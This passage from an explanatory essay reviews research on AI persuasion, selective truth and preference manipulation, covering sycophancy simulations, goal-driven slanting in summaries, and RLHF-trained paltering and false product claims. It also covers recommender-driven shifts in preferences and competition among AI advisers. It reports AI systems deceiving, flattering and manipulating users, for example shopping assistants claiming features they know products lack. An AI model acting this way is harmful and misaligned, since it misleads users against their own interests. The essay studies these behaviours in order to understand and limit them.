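The persuasion model doesn't account for changes in what the receiver wants. In the upgrade example, the user buys when the probability that the plan suits her is at least one half, because she considers buying an unsuitable plan and passing up a suitable one equally bad. Suppose that weeks of using the assistant make her more afraid of missing out, until passing up a suitable plan seems 7/3 times as bad as buying an unsuitable one. She will then buy at a probability of 0.3, which is already her prior, so the assistant can sell to everyone without running a comparison. A smaller shift also helps the assistant.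 If she would buy at 0.4, its best slanted comparison sells to 75 percent of users instead of 60.

Bayes plausibility limits only beliefs. No similar rule applies to preferences, so a system could push everyone's preferences in the same direction.

The guarantee that the user cannot lose by listening also stops making sense, because it depends on her goals staying the same. If the shift leads all 100 users to buy, 30 have chosen rightly by their old preferences, compared with 70 if nobody had bought. By their new preferences, buying is as good as not buying.

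An economist might reply that many apparent preference shifts are changes in belief. Someone who watches cookery videos may discover that she enjoys cooking, and the model can treat that as learning about a taste she already had. This explanation works for some cases, but not for the users in the 2022 simulation, who adapt their tastes to whatever they expect to see. The feed experiments can't distinguish changes in belief from changes in preference, since a person may feel warmer towards the other party because she has learned something about it or because she has come to care about different things.

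The distinction could matter in law. The 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited certain techniques that distort people's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues wanted the prohibition to also cover distorting preferences, because a system could shift someone's preferences now and change their behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to see.

### Compared with what?

People's preferences also change without AI. To say that a recommender harmed someone by changing her preferences, a critic needs some idea of how they would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal user who could see all the available content and process it without interference from a recommender's selection. Since nobody can observe such a user, they used a random recommender to approximate "natural" change.

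Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful about this approach in their 2023 paper. They list other things that "no recommender" could mean, including a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. They also ask what to do if people would naturally have become more polarized.

Choosing which posts to show people can change their political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithm or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.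 Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who had already been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing after it is switched off. An auditor would therefore detect the algorithm's influence by switching it on but not by switching it off. The comparison isn't perfect, because users had picked their original feed, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party.

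There may be no neutral baseline. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences through interaction with tools, media and each other, so any system that structures those interactions shapes what they want. On that view, even a random feed influences people's preferences.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and found problems with all of them. If the system serves a person's initial preferences, it can lock her into views she would otherwise have outgrown. If it serves her final ones, it can give her whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Tying it to the way her preferences would naturally develop rules out much of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. Their most cautious proposal permits only policies that every version of the person would consider at least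 as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

Another option is to ask people what they want to want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that platforms could later ask users whether they approve of how they have changed. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives a reason to think the answers would differ from preferences inferred from clicks. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits for themselves and kept using those limits into the final weeks, even without an incentive to do so.

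A user's later approval is weaker evidence than an answer given in advance. In another of the 2024 examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits, so she ends up content with a poor diet. She would approve of the change, but the assistant's influence produced that approval. Asking her beforehand avoids this problem but risks holding her to a wish she later has good reason to drop. Platforms may also prefer not to ask because, as Carroll and colleagues note, their interests conflict directly with what some users would say.

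## Evidence on the points in dispute

A rule against stating falsehoods might be enough at first if users who know how an AI picks its facts can correct for the slant, if AIs rarely slant true material, or if rival AIs supply what one leaves out. If none of these holds, the case for treating selective truth as manipulation in its own right is stronger.

### Does knowing the AI's strategy protect the user?

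Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. A common explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of sycophancy on a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule.

The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out 50 percent sure of it. In each round she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. The bot then draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5. In an impartial reply, the bot picks one of the two at random, while in a sycophantic reply it picks whichever best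 supports the opinion she has just voiced.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 percent and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They called a conversation catastrophic if the user ever became 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

With an impartial bot, fewer than 1 user in 100 became certain of the falsehood. With a bot that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence, half of users did. Limiting the bot to true facts lowered the rate, but it remained significantly above the impartial baseline even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. The paper's settings imply that a bot that is always sycophantic but never invents anything would eventually make about 15 percent of unsuspecting users certain of the falsehood.

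Selected facts can do this because the bot can pick whichever of the two pieces of evidence better suits the user's opinion. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64 percent of the time, although only 40 percent of all evidence does. Once she is about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, the next true fact she hears is more likely to strengthen her false belief than to weaken it.

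Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. She did much better at every setting, but still worse than with an impartial bot. When the bot could invent evidence, the rate was significantly above the baseline if between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the flattery was so obvious that she discounted it. When the bot kept to facts, the rate was significantly above the baseline from 20 percent upwards and kept rising. The paper cites measurements that put the share of sycophantic replies from leading models at 50 to 70 percent.

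Selected facts therefore misled informed users more than fabrications did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection leaves fainter statistical traces. Another likely reason is that true facts still carry some information, even when a flatterer chooses them. A bot that always invents support for a user's opinion would give the same reply whatever the truth was, so she learns to ignore it. A factual bot has to contradict her when both pieces of evidence do, which makes its agreement more believable. The unfavourable comparisons in the upgrade example have the same effect.

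Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, where a sender can also steer a receiver who knows its strategy. The comparison is limited because their bot doesn't steer users towards a fixed conclusion. It validates whatever the user says in each round, so it pushes a user who starts out leaning towards the truth further in that direction. The informed user also has to estimate how often the bot flatters her, while the receiver in the 2011 model knows the whole disclosure policy.

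The informed user's remaining risk is small in absolute terms. If she is right about how likely each level of sycophancy is, she is wrong at most 1 percent of the times she becomes 99 percent sure of something. Averaged over those levels, no more than about 1 percent of informed users can become that sure of the falsehood. She also still gains, on average, from listening to the bot rather than hearing nothing, whereas Chandra and colleagues compare it with an impartial bot. They point out, though, that even a tiny increase in risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

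Real people may not discount flattery so well. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

An experiment with human participants gives more reason for optimism. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Some first saw a card that disclosed this aim and showed the chatbot's instructions word for word, which is about as close as a real user can get to knowing the disclosure policy. The card reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on every issue, while a label had only a small effect. The consistency across issues is less striking because the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards one another. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps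 protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people a little about AI also has a protective effect.

If ignorance made people easy to persuade, covert persuasion should be especially powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

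This is reassuring about covert influence, but it doesn't show that openness makes persuasion more effective. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so it may have had few chances to argue, while the open one had a whole conversation. Velez and colleagues also don't mention any rule limiting the chatbot to true claims, so the experiment tests covert argument in general rather than selective truth. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a mark of manipulation, and it could be objectionable even when it has little effect.

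There is also direct evidence that a ban on falsehoods helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking to a model that promoted the theory than after talking to one that debunked it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But conspiracy theories are an easy case for such a rule because few true facts support them, while a company selling a decent product has plenty of true facts to choose from.

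The evidence on this question favours Evans and colleagues' order of priorities. Both a ban on falsehoods and knowledge of the AI's strategy greatly reduce the harm. But the ban alone leaves unsuspecting users exposed, and most people never see a chatbot's instructions.

### Do language models slant true material?

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave language models six facts about a decision, such as whether a family should join a health insurance plan. Three favoured joining and three counted against it. Each model summarised the facts twice. The first time, the model was asked only for a summary that used just those facts. The other time, it was given a role and a goal, such as that of an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join, but was never told to mislead anyone. The test covered 160 scenarios in eight fields. It used 12 set-ups, some of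 which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The models included 99.6 percent of the unfavourable facts without a goal and 98.5 percent with one, but the goal changed how they presented the facts. Giannouris and colleagues paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and found that the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often when the models had a goal. They also scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt. The average score rose by 0.20 when the models had a goal, and the increase was significant in all 12 set-ups.

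In the insurance example, the model described an annual limit of $8,900 on the family's costs as "just $8,900" and the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It also wrote that this restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the facts. A rule against negligent falsehoods might catch that addition, but it would be hard to apply to the word "just".

Bayesian persuasion doesn't explain this kind of slant well. A perfectly rational reader would get nearly the same facts from either summary and should reach the same decision. Order and wording matter to people who skim or are swayed by tone. Truthfulness amplification would help only if the user asked whether the summary was misleading, because a model asked about omissions could usually answer truthfully that it had left nothing out.

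To check whether the distortion scores matched human judgement, two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summaries were goal-driven. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading in 56 percent of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest scores, and in 14 percent on the 25 pairs with the lowest. Even in the highest-scoring pairs, the slant was often too mild for readers to object to.

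The shift in wording was also fairly easy to reduce. When Giannouris and colleagues instructed two small models not to soften or amplify any fact, it fell from 0.18 to 0.07 in one and from 0.23 to 0.09 in the other. Bigger models were not reliably more neutral, and step-by-step reasoning reduced distortion in some models and increased it in others.

The low rate of omission may not carry over to ordinary use. A model can easily fit six short facts into a summary, but when it summarises a hundred pages, it has to leave out most of the content, and a goal could affect what it omits.

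JANUS shows what models do when someone gives them a goal. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training can produce a similar tendency, focusing on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Among other things, it measures paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

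In their main test, an AI helps a customer who can see only the prices of three products, while the AI often knows their features as well. Training for customer satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8 percent. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the increase was only 7.9 percent. The shopping test also measured outright false claims and the harm done to customers:

| In the shopping test | Before training | After training |
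|---|---|---|
| AI claims a feature it knows the product lacks | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| AI claims a feature it has no information about | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Effect of paltering on the customer's payoff | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Effect of unverified claims on the customer's payoff | −0.58 | −0.53 |

After training, paltering did more damage than any other tactic measured, but the training also made the model state falsehoods far more often. A rule against falsehoods would have dealt with a large part of the problem, though nobody has shown whether a model trained under such a rule would palter more instead.

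The training results come from two small models that are well out of date. Liang and colleagues also tested several larger models without retraining them, and found that paltering increased when the AI had to serve both a user and a company whose interests conflicted, as the upgrade assistant must.

Their work also supports Evans and colleagues' worry that a ban on misleading truths would be hard to enforce. They had a language model judge the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a standard scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. When at least 80 percent of raters agreed, the model's verdict always matched theirs, so a regulator might be able to enforce a rule against the most blatant cases.

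In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models play the sender and receiver in Bayesian persuasion. The sender argued for a claim taken from online debates and similar sources, and the receiver rated its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning increased a much smaller sender's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38.

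These numbers depend heavily on which model receives the message. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a different receiver, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge the main receiver's reactions and found that its beliefs had shifted in a reasonable direction about four times in five.

Cheng and You's experiment is weaker evidence about selective truth than its theory suggests. They describe their subject as persuasion without deception, but the sender's instructions don't require it to tell the truth, and nothing in the game checks its facts. In one sample conversation, the sender cites several precise statistics, which the receiver accepts. The sender also never commits to a disclosure policy. The experiment does show that developers can train a model to be more persuasive by rewarding it for changing another model's position.

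The evidence supports Carroll and colleagues' view that models slant true material. Models do this when they have a goal, even if nobody asks them to mislead, and checking their facts would miss most of it. Liang and colleagues' results also show that models still produced plain falsehoods.

### Can competing AIs undo the slant?

A user who suspects one AI of selecting its facts can ask another. Collina and colleagues prove that this can work even if all the AIs are misaligned, provided that their biases cancel out.

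Their condition concerns utility functions, which assign a number to how much someone values each outcome. The user's utility must lie approximately in the convex hull of the AIs' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of theirs comes close to hers. If u is her utility, U₁, U₂ and so on are those of the AIs, the weights w are non-negative and add up to one, and c is any constant, then for every action and every state of the world:

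|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

The error ε measures how far the best average is from what she wants. No single AI has to be close.

Suppose the user in the upgrade example consults two advisers. Each gets one point if she makes the right choice. The first also gets two points if she buys the paid plan, and the second gets two points if she doesn't. The two-point bonus outweighs the one point for a right choice, so the first adviser always wants her to buy and the second never does. But exactly one of them gets the bonus whatever she chooses, so the average of their utilities is her own utility plus one point, and the condition holds exactly.

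For 100 users, the points work out as follows:

| What users learn | Users who buy | Right choices | First adviser's points | Second adviser's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| The slanted comparison | 60 | 70 | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Everything | 30 | 100 | 160 | 240 | 400 |

If the first adviser were the only one, it would use the slanted comparison and get 190 points. The second adviser gets only 150 points from that outcome and could get 240 by telling users everything, so it does. If both advisers kept quiet, the first would gain 90 points by speaking up. Any outcome in which users make mistakes gives the advisers fewer than 400 points in total, so at least one of them does worse than it would under full disclosure. The only stable outcome is therefore the one in which every user chooses correctly.

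Collina and colleagues' general proof follows the same steps. In any Nash equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing its strategy alone, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. They give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs from several drug companies. Each AI prefers good treatments but also favours its own company's drugs, and these biases cancel if all the companies take part.

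The result depends on several assumptions. Each AI must commit to a way of conversing, and the user must know what it is. Everyone must share the same prior, and the AIs must all have the same information. In the simplest version, the user consults all of them, and an aligned AI could have taught her the best action. The AIs must also be in equilibrium and must not collude.

Collina and colleagues relax some of these requirements. In one version, the user reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes makes mistakes, and it is enough that an aligned AI could have taught her roughly how good each option is. In another, she tests all the AIs, works out which serves her best on average, and uses only that one. This is closer to how people and companies choose a chatbot, and the AIs compete to be chosen. But she has to be able to tell which AI serves her best. A user who can't detect a slant may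 well pick the one that flatters her most.

The advisers' biases also have to differ. If both advisers earned their bonus when the user bought the paid plan, any average of their utilities would contain the same bonus, and neither would have a reason to correct the other. AI companies share some interests, such as keeping people on their products. If training on user ratings makes all chatbots sycophantic, as Chandra and colleagues suggest it tends to, a second chatbot may flatter the user too.

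Competition among AIs cannot reveal information that none of them has. A rival could correct the slanted comparison only if it could run a fair test of its own.

Collina and colleagues checked how often a mixture of AIs comes close to what a person wants. In one test they reworded a prompt to create 100 AI personas and compared their ethical judgements with those from the original prompt. In others they used people's film ratings and answers to opinion polls. In every case, the best weighted average was substantially closer to the target than the best single AI was. Only the size of the improvement is informative, because the average can put all its weight on one AI and so can never do worse than the best one. Random differences between reworded prompts are also more likely to cancel out than the commercial interests of companies in the same business.

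In simulations where AIs competed to be chosen, users did at least as well as the theory predicts. That confirms the reasoning under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that real AI companies behave this way.

If competition did work like this, society could rely on rivals to expose selective truths and wouldn't need a rule against them. That would support starting with the narrow standard. So far, the evidence that competition works this way is almost entirely theoretical, and it is weakest where AI companies' interests coincide. Carroll and colleagues' concern about selective truth still applies in those cases.
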